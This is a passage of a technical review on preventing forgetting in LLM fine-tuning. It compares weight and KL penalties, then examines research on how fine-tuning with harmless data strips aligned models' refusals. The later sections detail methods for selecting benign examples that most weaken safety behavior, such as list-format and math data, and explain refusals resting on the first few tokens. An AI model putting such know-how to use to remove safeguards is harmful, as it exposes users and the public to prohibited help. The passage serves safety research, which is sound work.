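The KL penalty recovered only 2 of the 11 points lost on general tests and none of the lost ability to follow translation instructions. Scholz and colleagues explain that it limits change only on translation inputs, where the model has to change, and leaves its answers to other prompts unconstrained. The penalty's strength, 0.05, was also low. With a forward KL of that strength, the best prediction for a single training token, taken alone, is a mixture of about 95 percent the training answer and 5 percent the original model's probabilities. In earlier trials with a 1-billion-parameter model, some stronger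 settings made translation worse than unprotected fine-tuning did.

EWC did far better on the general tests, but the comparison between penalizing weight changes and penalizing output changes was uneven. Scholz and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix from general instruction data, while the KL penalty used only translations. They did not test a KL penalty on general prompts. Thinking Machines trained on general prompts in its second phase and recovered most of the lost instruction following.

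The last two rows of the table show that even training directly on the desired behavior may not preserve it beyond the prompts used. Adding examples of the translation instructions kept the score at 67.0 when the test used the same wording as the examples, but the score dropped to 33.7 when the wording differed, barely above the score with no protection.

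## Choosing between a weight penalty and an output penalty

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several measures of how far fine-tuning had moved a model. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs predicted forgetting far better than any measure of weight change. In later experiments, output penalties sometimes preserved much more of a model's old abilities than weight penalties did, but sometimes they preserved almost nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from the prompts used to compute the penalty.

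### Which distance predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by SFT and some by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding. The models trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. The SFT models reached similar accuracy on the new task, but their benchmark scores fell much more.

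Finding the cause took many more training runs than is practical with a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognize clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For the parity task, the network answered by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so very different output probabilities could be equally accurate. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone, producing about 500 models per training method, and measured how much each model had forgotten about clothing.

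The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure accounted for. The output measures used only images of digits, so they required no clothing data.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
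| Hidden activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

In the language model, forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The weight figures come only from the small network, and they don't include plain Euclidean distance, which L2-SP penalizes. But the Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting much less well than KL, even though it was computed using clothing images to identify which weights mattered, information that L2-SP doesn't have.

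The number of changed weights can also be misleading. Reinforcement learning seemed to leave most weights unchanged, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small changes. When they trained in a more precise format, the models performed just as well and no weights stayed unchanged.

A measure that predicts forgetting may not prevent it when used as a penalty. Scholz and colleagues penalized KL on their new task, translation, and the model lost almost as much of its other abilities as it did without the penalty. To find out whether a smaller KL reduces forgetting, one has to change the KL deliberately and measure how much the model forgets.

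### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Suppose the small network sees a handwritten 4 and gives probability 0.4 to "4", 0.2 to "0", and 0.4 to odd digits. It can become fully accurate by reducing the probability of odd digits to zero and scaling "4" and "0" up proportionally to 0.67 and 0.33. The reverse KL from the original is then −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, the smallest possible for a fully accurate answer. Training on an SFT dataset that labels every even digit "0" also makes the network fully accurate, but the reverse KL is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

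Reinforcement learning tends toward the nearer solution because it is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just generated. If training keeps only the correct answers, two thirds of them are "4" and one third are "0". As β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective used in RLHF approaches the same distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on rewarded answers ends at the fully accurate policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, even with no KL term in the objective.

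The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and updates that match the filtered answers almost perfectly. It also assumes that the policies the model can represent form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, and that at least one of them is fully accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent generally don't form an exponential family.

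The condition on updates is also unrealistic, because an ordinary training step is small. In a model with a separate score for each answer, one such step raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability. In the example, the 2-to-1 ratio of "4" to "0" would therefore grow. Even if "4" ended with all the probability, the reverse KL would be 0.92 nats, well below the 1.61 of the SFT labels. The theorem is better read as describing a tendency than a guarantee.

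To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the nearest fully accurate distribution for every digit image and drew SFT labels from it. Models trained on these "oracle" labels forgot even less than models trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the output distribution a model learns rather than the algorithm used to train it.

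For a task with many acceptable answers, a developer can use this without adding a penalty by drawing several answers from the reference model, keeping the correct ones, and using them for SFT. In a test on science questions, a closely related method, which repeatedly trained the model on its own latest correct answers, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning.

### Learning facts from documents

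That approach can't teach a model facts it doesn't know, because the model would almost never produce them on its own. The company with the internal documents has this problem. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models on either 5,000 synthetic news passages about changes in the world or 3,226 biomedical documents.

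They tested whether forward KL's predictive power carried over to models trained on documents by correlating each model's KL on its training documents with its losses in instruction following and mathematics. Across two starting models, two datasets and two tests, the eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. But each correlation used only six trained models, and with six points it must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. The results therefore don't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' finding, but they don't support relying on it when a model learns from documents.

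Padmanabhan and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a KL penalty on the training documents (β = 0.1), and LoRA. Each cell of the table gives the score on questions about the news passages, followed by the score on IF-eval, the instruction-following test.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning | With KL penalty | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 / 80.7 | 40.9 / 65.8 | 40.1 / 69.8 | 35.6 / 75.9 |
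| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 / 85.3 | 35.1 / 68.1 | 33.7 / 64.9 | 31.0 / 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 / 72.7 | 44.6 / 64.4 | 37.4 / 70.0 | 45.0 / 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 / 85.5 | 35.4 / 75.5 | 30.8 / 77.8 | 29.9 / 88.0 |

The KL penalty helped instruction following in three of the four models and hurt it in Llama. LoRA preserved more than ordinary fine-tuning in all four, but three of them learned less with it. Having the original model rephrase the documents first, so that their wording was closer to its own, didn't reliably help. Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score fell to 49.9 with rephrased news.

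Changing the learning rate worked about as well as LoRA. In the table, all methods for a given model used the same rate, chosen for how well the model learned the new material. Padmanabhan and colleagues then tried ten rates for ordinary fine-tuning. Among the runs that lost at most about five points on instruction following, mathematics or coding, they picked the one that learned the new material best. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.3 on the news and 76.7 on instruction following, and Llama scored 33.9 and 82.0, slightly better than LoRA on both measures. These scores are inflated because the same tests were used to select the runs and to report the results. Still, a developer should try several learning rates before crediting a penalty with an improvement.

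The paper's own method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), mainly optimizes for closeness in outputs. Suppose a document announces a new refund period and then describes how refunds work. A frozen copy of the original model is given the announcement and predicts the tokens of the next sentence. The model being trained must match those predictions without the announcement, so it has to store the information in its weights. Training minimizes the forward KL from the frozen copy's predictions to the trained model's.

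An ordinary KL penalty on the documents pulls the model toward predictions made without the new information. In DiSC, the reference model is given that information, so the model can match the reference while learning the facts. With the learning rate chosen by the same rule as before, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.2 on the news and 77.7 on instruction following, and Llama scored 44.9 and 79.1. Both learned more than they had with ordinary fine-tuning at any of the settings above, and kept most of their instruction following.

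### When new facts overwrite old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared several weight methods with an output penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 16,000 questions about topics such as capitals and the countries of origin of artworks. The model already knew the answers to half of the questions. To measure forgetting, they tested it on other facts that it knew before training and that did not appear in the training data.

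Their output penalty, self-distillation, is the forward KL from a frozen copy of the model, computed on the training questions. They took this copy after one pass through the known facts, when the model had learned the question format but no new facts.

| Method | Held-out known facts correct (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay toward zero | 80.4 | 90.9 |
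| Squared distance from a snapshot | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at about 93 percent early in training. The best weight method preserved about 5 points more than standard SFT, and self-distillation preserved about 13 more, with little difference in what the model learned. A much stronger EWC penalty raised the held-out score to 86.9 percent, but the model learned only 44.4 percent of the new facts. Self-distillation also worked in two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where it kept about 95 percent of the held-out facts, compared with 85 to 86 percent for standard SFT.

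The distance penalty in the table is a variant of L2-SP that pulls the weights toward a snapshot taken during fine-tuning instead of toward the original weights. Its strength was set so that its gradient matched the size of the self-distillation gradient. In a related test with synthetic facts, however, Kaplan and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced forgetting only by impairing learning.

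The prompts used for the KL penalty were also good, because half of the training questions covered known facts of the same kinds as the held-out ones. EWC used similar information, since Kaplan and colleagues computed its Fisher matrix on known facts, but it did 8 points worse than the KL penalty.

To explain the gap, the researchers taught the model that invented places belonged to particular countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and by 2.1 points with the identifiers. With a million facts, the drop reached 39 points for realistic names but stayed between 0 and 4 points for identifiers.

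Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each place has an internal representation, a list of numbers, that a weight matrix maps to a country. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds a small change to the matrix. The effect on Milan is roughly

step size × push toward Greece × overlap of Bergadena and Milan,

where the overlap is the inner product of the two representations. Random identifiers overlap less with Milan, so they disturb it less. The size of the weight change depends on the new fact alone, so it can be the same in both cases. L2-SP then charges equally for a harmful change and a nearly harmless one. The neural tangent kernel describes the same kind of spillover for a whole network. Kaplan and colleagues present their model as qualitative: it predicts which names cause more forgetting but not how many points the model loses.

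The effect of self-distillation depended on when the reference copy was frozen. A copy of the starting model made learning much slower and led to the lowest accuracy on held-out facts, perhaps because it hadn't yet learned the question format and kept pulling the new model away from that format. A copy made after one training pass worked best. A company that wants to keep its assistant's refusals could safely use such a copy only if the early training hadn't already weakened them.

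Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Before training, the model got 82.0 percent of the tested facts right. It got 79.5 percent right after standard SFT and 85.2 percent after self-distillation. A judge model also preferred the self-distilled model's answers slightly more often. The tested facts came from the Alpaca examples, so this result doesn't show whether the penalty protects facts that the training data never mention.

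A developer who only needs a new format or style can instead train a subset of the weights. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights of the small model, it learned the question format and kept 93.1 percent of the held-out facts, but it learned just 1 percent of the new ones. In the larger models, this worked only when they trained a single type of attention matrix.

### When both penalties preserve old abilities

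The choice matters less when learning the new task doesn't harm old abilities. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Janus-Pro-7B, a model that answers questions about images and also generates them. They compared five training objectives, including L2-SP and a reverse-KL penalty, at a matched size of weight change. The model learned the target best with the KL penalty, and the amount it learned differed by up to a factor of two across objectives. None of the five measurably harmed abilities outside the target, so the output penalty's advantage in this comparison was that the model learned more.

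That changed when Colasurdo and colleagues trained the same adapter on several tasks in a row. Training on Welsh text lowered the model's perplexity on Welsh, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, from 40.7 to 9.6. They then trained it to generate anime-style images, with a KL penalty only on its image outputs. Its perplexity rose to 4,634 on Welsh and from 12.2 to 229.8 on general English text, and in a free-writing test it produced only blank space. The KL penalty did not cover text, so nothing in the loss opposed these changes.

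Adding a KL penalty on general English text kept English perplexity at 13.5, close to the original model's 13.7, and the model learned the image style equally well. Welsh perplexity still rose to 168.8. The reference was the original model, which predicted Welsh poorly, so staying close to it couldn't preserve what the model had learned in the first run. A developer who fine-tunes in stages needs a reference model that already has the abilities the next stage should preserve.

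Weight distance would have been a poor warning here. The relative change was 1.9 percent after the Welsh run and 2.8 percent after the image run, when the model could no longer write. A third run, on medical text, raised the change to 3.3 percent but brought English perplexity back down to 12.1. L2-SP might have prevented some of the damage, but Colasurdo and colleagues didn't try it in the sequence of runs. Most of their results come from a single random seed.

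Weight and output penalties performed almost identically in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, where Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to find useful instructions for AI agents in a library of 34,396. With aggressive LoRA training on synthetic tasks, the share of correct instructions that appeared in the top ten fell from 85 to 65 percent on one set of real tasks. The share stayed at 85 percent in versions with L2-SP, EWC, an output KL penalty or a penalty on changed embeddings, and all four versions scored between 60.7 and 60.8 percent on new synthetic tasks. But that set contained only ten real tasks, and another contained 21, so these tests could hardly have revealed a difference between the penalties. The scores may also be similar because of something else the four runs shared, such as a gentler training recipe.

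### Averaging the weights after training

A developer can also reduce forgetting after fine-tuning is over, by averaging the old and new weights:

θ = θ0 + w(θ_new − θ0),

where w is between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5, every weight ends halfway between its original and fine-tuned values. With LoRA, this only means multiplying the added matrix BA by w.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments on preserving abilities through RLHF, averaging gave a better trade-off than either penalty in nearly all comparisons. The trade-off depended on which layers they averaged, so they then used different averaging ratios for different layers.

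The quadratic approximations from earlier show why averaging can work well. Suppose fine-tuning has reached the lowest loss on the new task. Moving a fraction w of the way from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones leaves (1 − w)² of the original excess loss, while the KL from the reference falls to w² of its full value. At w = 0.5, the model keeps 75 percent of the improvement on the new task with 25 percent of the KL, and at w = 0.7, it keeps 91 percent with 49 percent.

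Averaging shrinks the weight change equally in every direction, while L2-SP shrinks it most in directions where the new task's loss is flat. If training reaches the minimum of the penalized loss, L2-SP attains the lowest training loss possible at its distance from θ0. Averaging could then give a better trade-off only if forgetting depended on something besides Euclidean distance, or if low training loss didn't lead to good performance. Averaging could also give a better trade-off in short runs because they rarely reach the minimum.

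Averaging requires no extra computation during training, and a developer can compare several values of w without retraining. The company would average toward its aligned chat model, which would help preserve the refusals it wants to keep, but the model would lose some of its knowledge of the documents. The quadratic estimate is unreliable for behavior that changes suddenly, such as a refusal by a very confident model, so the company would have to test the model at each value of w it considers.

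### Memory, computation and prompts

In full fine-tuning, L2-SP and an output penalty both need a second set of weights, but the output penalty also requires running the reference model. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so running the reference model on the training data adds about a third to the computation in each step. If the developer instead applies the penalty to an equal amount of additional text, the model being trained has to process that text too, and the total computation rises to about 2.3 times the original.

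The developer can instead run the reference once on a fixed set of prompts and save its probabilities. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, that takes 256 kilobytes for each token of text, or 256 gigabytes for a million tokens. Saving only the probabilities of the most likely tokens takes less space but discards those of rare tokens. With LoRA, an output penalty doesn't need a second copy either, because switching off the adapter restores the reference model, as in the experiments by Colasurdo and colleagues.

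For most developers, the choice of prompts for the KL penalty matters more than the computation it requires. A penalty computed on the new task's data may do little to preserve other behavior, as the translation and news experiments showed. A penalty on general prompts interferes less with learning and covers more of the behavior the developer wants to keep. The company should therefore compute the KL against its aligned chat model, on a broad mix of ordinary requests and requests the model should refuse.

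A weight penalty also limits changes in the model's outputs on inputs nobody thought to sample. But if the task requires large weight changes, a penalty strong enough to prevent forgetting will also prevent learning, as the strongest EWC setting did. An output penalty on separate prompts lets the weights change as much as the task requires.

### When a weight penalty is the better choice

A weight penalty is worth trying when the developer can't write representative prompts for the behavior they want to preserve. In the translation experiments, selective projection decay used no prompts from outside the task, yet it preserved the ability to follow translation instructions far better than EWC or the KL penalty. The KL penalty used the wrong prompts in that comparison, but a developer who doesn't know which behavior is at risk may choose the wrong prompts too.

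A weight penalty is also attractive when the model can learn the new task without moving far from its pretrained weights, as in the movie-review experiments by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues. To check for this, a developer can train with several penalty strengths and plot the new-task score against weight distance. If the score levels off at a short distance, further movement adds risk without improving the score, and L2-SP can limit that movement with little effect on new-task performance. If the score keeps rising with distance, a developer using the penalty will have to choose between learning and retention.

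Many developers will have prompts for only some of the behaviors they want to preserve, which is a reason to use both penalties. A KL penalty can protect the behaviors covered by the chosen prompts, while a mild weight penalty limits unnecessary weight changes that could affect other behaviors. The experiments above offer little direct evidence for this combination. The closest experiment, by Colasurdo and colleagues, combined a KL penalty on text and images with LoRA, not with a weight penalty. A developer who tries both penalties should tune the learning rate first, then add one penalty at a time and judge each by behaviors that the KL prompts don't cover.

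## How brief fine-tuning removes safety behavior

After training on as few as 100 harmless examples, an aligned chat model can stop refusing most of the requests it used to refuse. Researchers reported the problem in 2023 and have since found it in newer models. They have proposed several explanations, and how much a penalty on weight distance should protect against the problem depends on which is right.

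### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on common instruction datasets such as Alpaca. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through Alpaca, 31.8 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received a 5.

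In both models, the damage was consistently among the worst for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, but more passes through the data did not always increase it. Deliberately harmful training data does more damage than harmless data, but harmless data is the more likely problem for the company with the internal documents, because a filter for harmful content would find nothing to remove.

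He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's safety behavior when used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples and tested it on 520 harmful instructions, using GPT-3.5 to score the answers for harmfulness. None of the original model's answers received the top score. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, an average of 13.0 percent did, although this varied a lot between runs. After training on the 100 examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of harmful examples, the rate was 71.0 percent. One pass through all of Alpaca gave a rate of 34.6 percent.

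Many of the selected examples asked for lists or calculations, so He and colleagues tested those formats separately. Fine-tuning on 100 random list requests gave a rate of 39.4 percent, and fine-tuning on 100 math problems gave 56.3 percent. Rewriting only the answers in a random set of examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. The examples selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat also did more damage than random ones to three other models. For one of these, Llama-3-8B, the rate was 57.0 percent with the selected examples and 25.9 percent with random ones.

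### The same effect in newer models

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used each model as released and in two versions with additional safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version answered unsafely on the same kind of policy-based benchmark that Qi and colleagues used.

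| Model | Before | 100 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, about 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
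| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, about 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples undid most refusals in every version. A Llama model safety-trained with DPO did no better, going from 0 to 67.0 percent. LoRA gave much more protection, but part of it disappeared with 5,000 examples.

The measured loss of safety depends on the benchmark. On StrongReject, the released Llama model resisted 44.8 percent of harmful requests, and the version further trained on about 10,000 safety examples resisted 90.5 percent. Fine-tuning that version on 100 Alpaca examples lowered its rate to 47.0 percent, which removed nearly all of the gain from the additional safety training but left the model about as safe as the released one. In the table above, the same fine-tuned version was far less safe than the released model.

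Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild by comparison. That is fair for Qwen, whose MMLU score fell from 74.3 to 69.7 percent after 100 examples. But the released Llama model's score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, losing almost a third of its advantage over guessing, which gives 25 percent on this four-option test. After 5,000 examples, it scored only 28.0 percent. The training was evidently harsh enough to damage general ability as well as refusals, and a gentler run might preserve more of both.

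### How far the weights can move

The training settings put a rough limit on how far the weights could have moved. Guo and colleagues trained for 25 steps (five passes over the 100 examples in batches of 20) at a learning rate of 0.00005. He and colleagues used the same settings. Since Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, a weight could move only about 0.00125 in total.

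That is still more than a thousand times the per-weight change that shifted the score by 1 in the earlier million-weight example. Even in a less sensitive real network, 25 steps can change the weights enough to alter behavior if the changes are coordinated.

An ordinary L2-SP penalty would hardly affect such a run. Over 25 steps, the decoupled version with α = 0.1 would undo about 0.01 percent of the weights' displacement. Based on the earlier comparison with early stopping, ending the run after 25 steps already restrains the flatter directions roughly as much as L2-SP with α = 800. These models therefore seem to have lost their refusals despite a restraint far stronger than most explicit penalties.

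### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. In support of this, He and colleagues cite several papers, including *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by Qi, Panda and others. An answer that begins "I'm sorry, but" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that begins "1. The first step is" will probably continue with instructions.

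Suppose a model refuses in 99 percent of the answers it starts with refusing words, and complies in 99 percent of the answers it starts with compliant words. If fine-tuning lowers the chance of a refusing start from 99 to 10 percent and changes nothing else, the overall refusal rate falls from 98 to 11 percent. The model would still contain almost everything it had learned about refusing, but it would rarely start an answer with words that lead to a refusal.

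This would explain why lists are so damaging. Training on answers that begin with "1." makes that beginning more likely in general, including after a harmful request. The experiment with rewritten answers supports this, since it changed only the format of the answers. He et al. also found that gradients from the first ten tokens of an answer were more informative for selecting harmful subsets than gradients from the whole answer.

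Guo and colleagues also tested the idea by making the damaged Llama models begin every answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. In the version with about 10,000 safety examples, the share of unsafe answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. In the version with 256 examples, it fell from 85.7 to 34.9 percent. The first few tokens seem to account for nearly all the damage in the first model but only part of it in the second.

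If this explanation is right, a uniform weight penalty protects refusals only indirectly. Let m be the model's score for a refusing start minus its score for a compliant one, and let G be the length of the gradient of m with respect to the weights. The smallest weight change that makes the two starts equally likely has length about m/G, and the L2-SP penalty for that change is (α/2)(m/G)². A refusing start with probability 0.99 has m ≈ 4.6. With G = 100 and α = 0.1, the change has length 0.046 and the penalty is only about 0.0001, which a small gain on the new task would outweigh. Some methods for protecting a chosen behavior act on these first tokens directly.

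### A small share of the weights

Refusals may also depend on relatively few weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Wei and others in which removing a particular 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety behavior, while removing a random 3 percent had a negligible effect.

L2-SP restrains the other 97 percent of weights just as strongly, even though they matter little for refusals. A penalty weighted by importance, such as EWC, should do better if it can identify the right weights. But removing a weight sets it to zero, which is usually a much larger change than 25 steps of fine-tuning can make. The experiment therefore shows that refusals depend on the removed weights, but not that small changes to those weights would affect refusals.

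Three percent is also a large share when the change is random. In a model with 7 billion weights, it is 210 million weights, and the part of a random change that falls on them would have about 17 percent of the change's total length, or 3 percent of its squared length. Anyone arguing that random changes are harmless has to assume that refusals depend on far fewer than 210 million directions, each of which can combine many weights.

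### Why a random change should do little harm

Springer and colleagues make that assumption. They start from the expansion KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix on safety prompts, and suppose that only d directions have much curvature. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction in a space of n dimensions, the sensitive directions would get a share of about d/n of the squared length. For a random move of length η, the expected harm is approximately

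(η²/2n) · Tr(F),

where Tr(F) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, each with a curvature of 100. A weight change of length 0.1 in a random direction would cause an expected KL divergence of about 0.00000007 nats. A change of the same length along one sensitive direction would cause 0.5 nats, about 7 million times as much.

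Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can remove most refusals, even though this argument suggests that training on an unrelated task should be safe. A direction chosen without regard to refusals would almost certainly miss the sensitive ones, so fine-tuning can't be moving the weights in a random direction. Either its first steps already point partly toward the sensitive directions, or something steers it toward them later.

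### How curvature can steer training toward harm

Springer and colleagues propose a form of steering that comes from the new task's own loss. Let g be the gradient of that loss at the start of fine-tuning and H its Hessian. Let t be the amount of training, which for plain gradient descent is the learning rate times the number of steps. For small t,

θ(t) − θ0 ≈ −t·g + ½t²·Hg.

The first term is movement in the initial direction. The second appears because the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg can have one.

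An example with two weights shows how this works. Let u and s be the changes in the two weights, and suppose that refusals depend only on s, with a curvature of 100. Near the start, the fine-tuning loss is −u + us. At first the loss slopes only in the direction of u, so training raises u without changing s. But the slope in the direction of s equals u, so as u grows, training starts to lower s. After training for time t, u has risen by about t and s has fallen by about ½t².

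The harm is then ½ · 100 · (½t²)², or 12.5t⁴. At t = 0.1 it is 0.00125 nats, and at t = 0.2 it is 0.02 nats, so doubling the length of the run multiplies the harm by 16. If the loss had sloped toward s with slope 1 from the start, s would have moved by t, and the harm would be 50t². That is 0.5 nats at t = 0.1 and 2 nats at t = 0.2, so doubling the length of the run would multiply the harm by only 4.

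The fourth-power law describes a slower start than the square law, followed by a steeper rise. It could explain why some models seem stable for several steps and then fail abruptly. It fits less naturally with cases where refusals drop within the first five steps, which Springer and colleagues also cite as evidence.

Their theorem requires three conditions:

- The curvature of F is concentrated in a few directions, as in the example with 1,000 of them.
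- The first gradient, g, has almost no component in those directions.
- Hg does have a component there. After scaling by the square root of F, its length is at least γ.

The paper defines γ inconsistently. Its informal summary leaves out the scaling by F and gives harm proportional to λγ²t⁴, where λ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions. The formal definition already includes the curvature in γ, so the harm is proportional to γ²t⁴. In the two-weight example, the informal γ is 1 and the formal γ is 10. Each gives a harm of 12.5t⁴ in its own formula, but using the formal γ in the informal formula would overstate the harm a hundredfold.

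The proof also has a gap because it subtracts an error that can grow as fast as t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative where the theorem is supposed to apply. The law needs a further condition that keeps this error small. As with EWC, F computed at the starting weights can badly underestimate the loss of very confident refusals.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable, but this is true only under certain conditions, one of which is that fine-tuning steers the weights toward the sensitive directions. A task whose Hg avoids those directions would not cause this kind of harm.

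If curvature is the cause, L2-SP does little at first. Adding the penalty changes the expansion to −t·g + ½t²(Hg + αg). Since g has no component in the sensitive directions, neither does αg, so the drift toward them in this expansion is the same for any α. The penalty starts to matter once αt is near 1. With a large α and enough training, u in the example settles near 1/α and s near −1/α². Doubling α then halves what the model learns but divides the harm by 16, so a strong penalty would reduce harm much more than learning. Halving the length of a short run would have the same effect.

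### Whether the first step already favors harm

He and colleagues' selection method offers a way to test whether the first step is really as harmless as Springer and colleagues assume. Let g_harm be the average gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_safe the average gradient of the loss on refusals of the same requests. One training step with gradient g and learning rate η changes the log-odds of a harmful answer over a refusal by about

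η · g · (g_harm − g_safe).

He and colleagues ranked examples by this quantity, but with normalized gradients. After fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples, the model gave harmful answers 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent after fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked. A calculation based on the first step alone therefore predicted much of the damage from these sets, and this result fits the square law better than the fourth-power law.

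Guo and colleagues concluded instead that conflict between the gradients makes the damage worse but isn't needed to cause it. They ranked examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on even the 100 least similar examples gave the Llama models unsafe-answer rates of 52.7 to 54.6 percent, compared with 63.4 to 83.0 percent for random examples.

But that ranking, as Guo and colleagues describe it, leaves out the comparison with refusals. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found that the ranking works poorly without this comparison. Models fine-tuned on the lowest-ranked examples gave harmful answers 53.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for the highest-ranked. Guo and colleagues also tried another group's selection method. Fine-tuning on its low-conflict sets led to harmful answers 61.8 to 70.6 percent of the time, in one case more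 often than fine-tuning on random examples. Their results show that it is hard to find safe examples in Alpaca, but don't rule out the first step as the main cause.

A developer could use the better ranking to choose training data. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, it gave harmful answers 41.0 percent of the time. With the 100 lowest-ranked problems, the rate was 19.4 percent. Accuracy on 500 math questions was 21.0 and 19.2 percent, respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. The original model's rate of harmful answers was zero, so even the safer set did considerable damage.

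### Testing overlap with the sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues tested part of their account on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned both on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for the six datasets without openly harmful requests.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
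|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |

The Alpaca examples were selected for Llama-2-7B-Chat using He and colleagues' method, but they were just as damaging to the newer Llama model under full fine-tuning.

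To predict the damage, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score for each weight matrix,

(RΔW)ᵀ F (RΔW),

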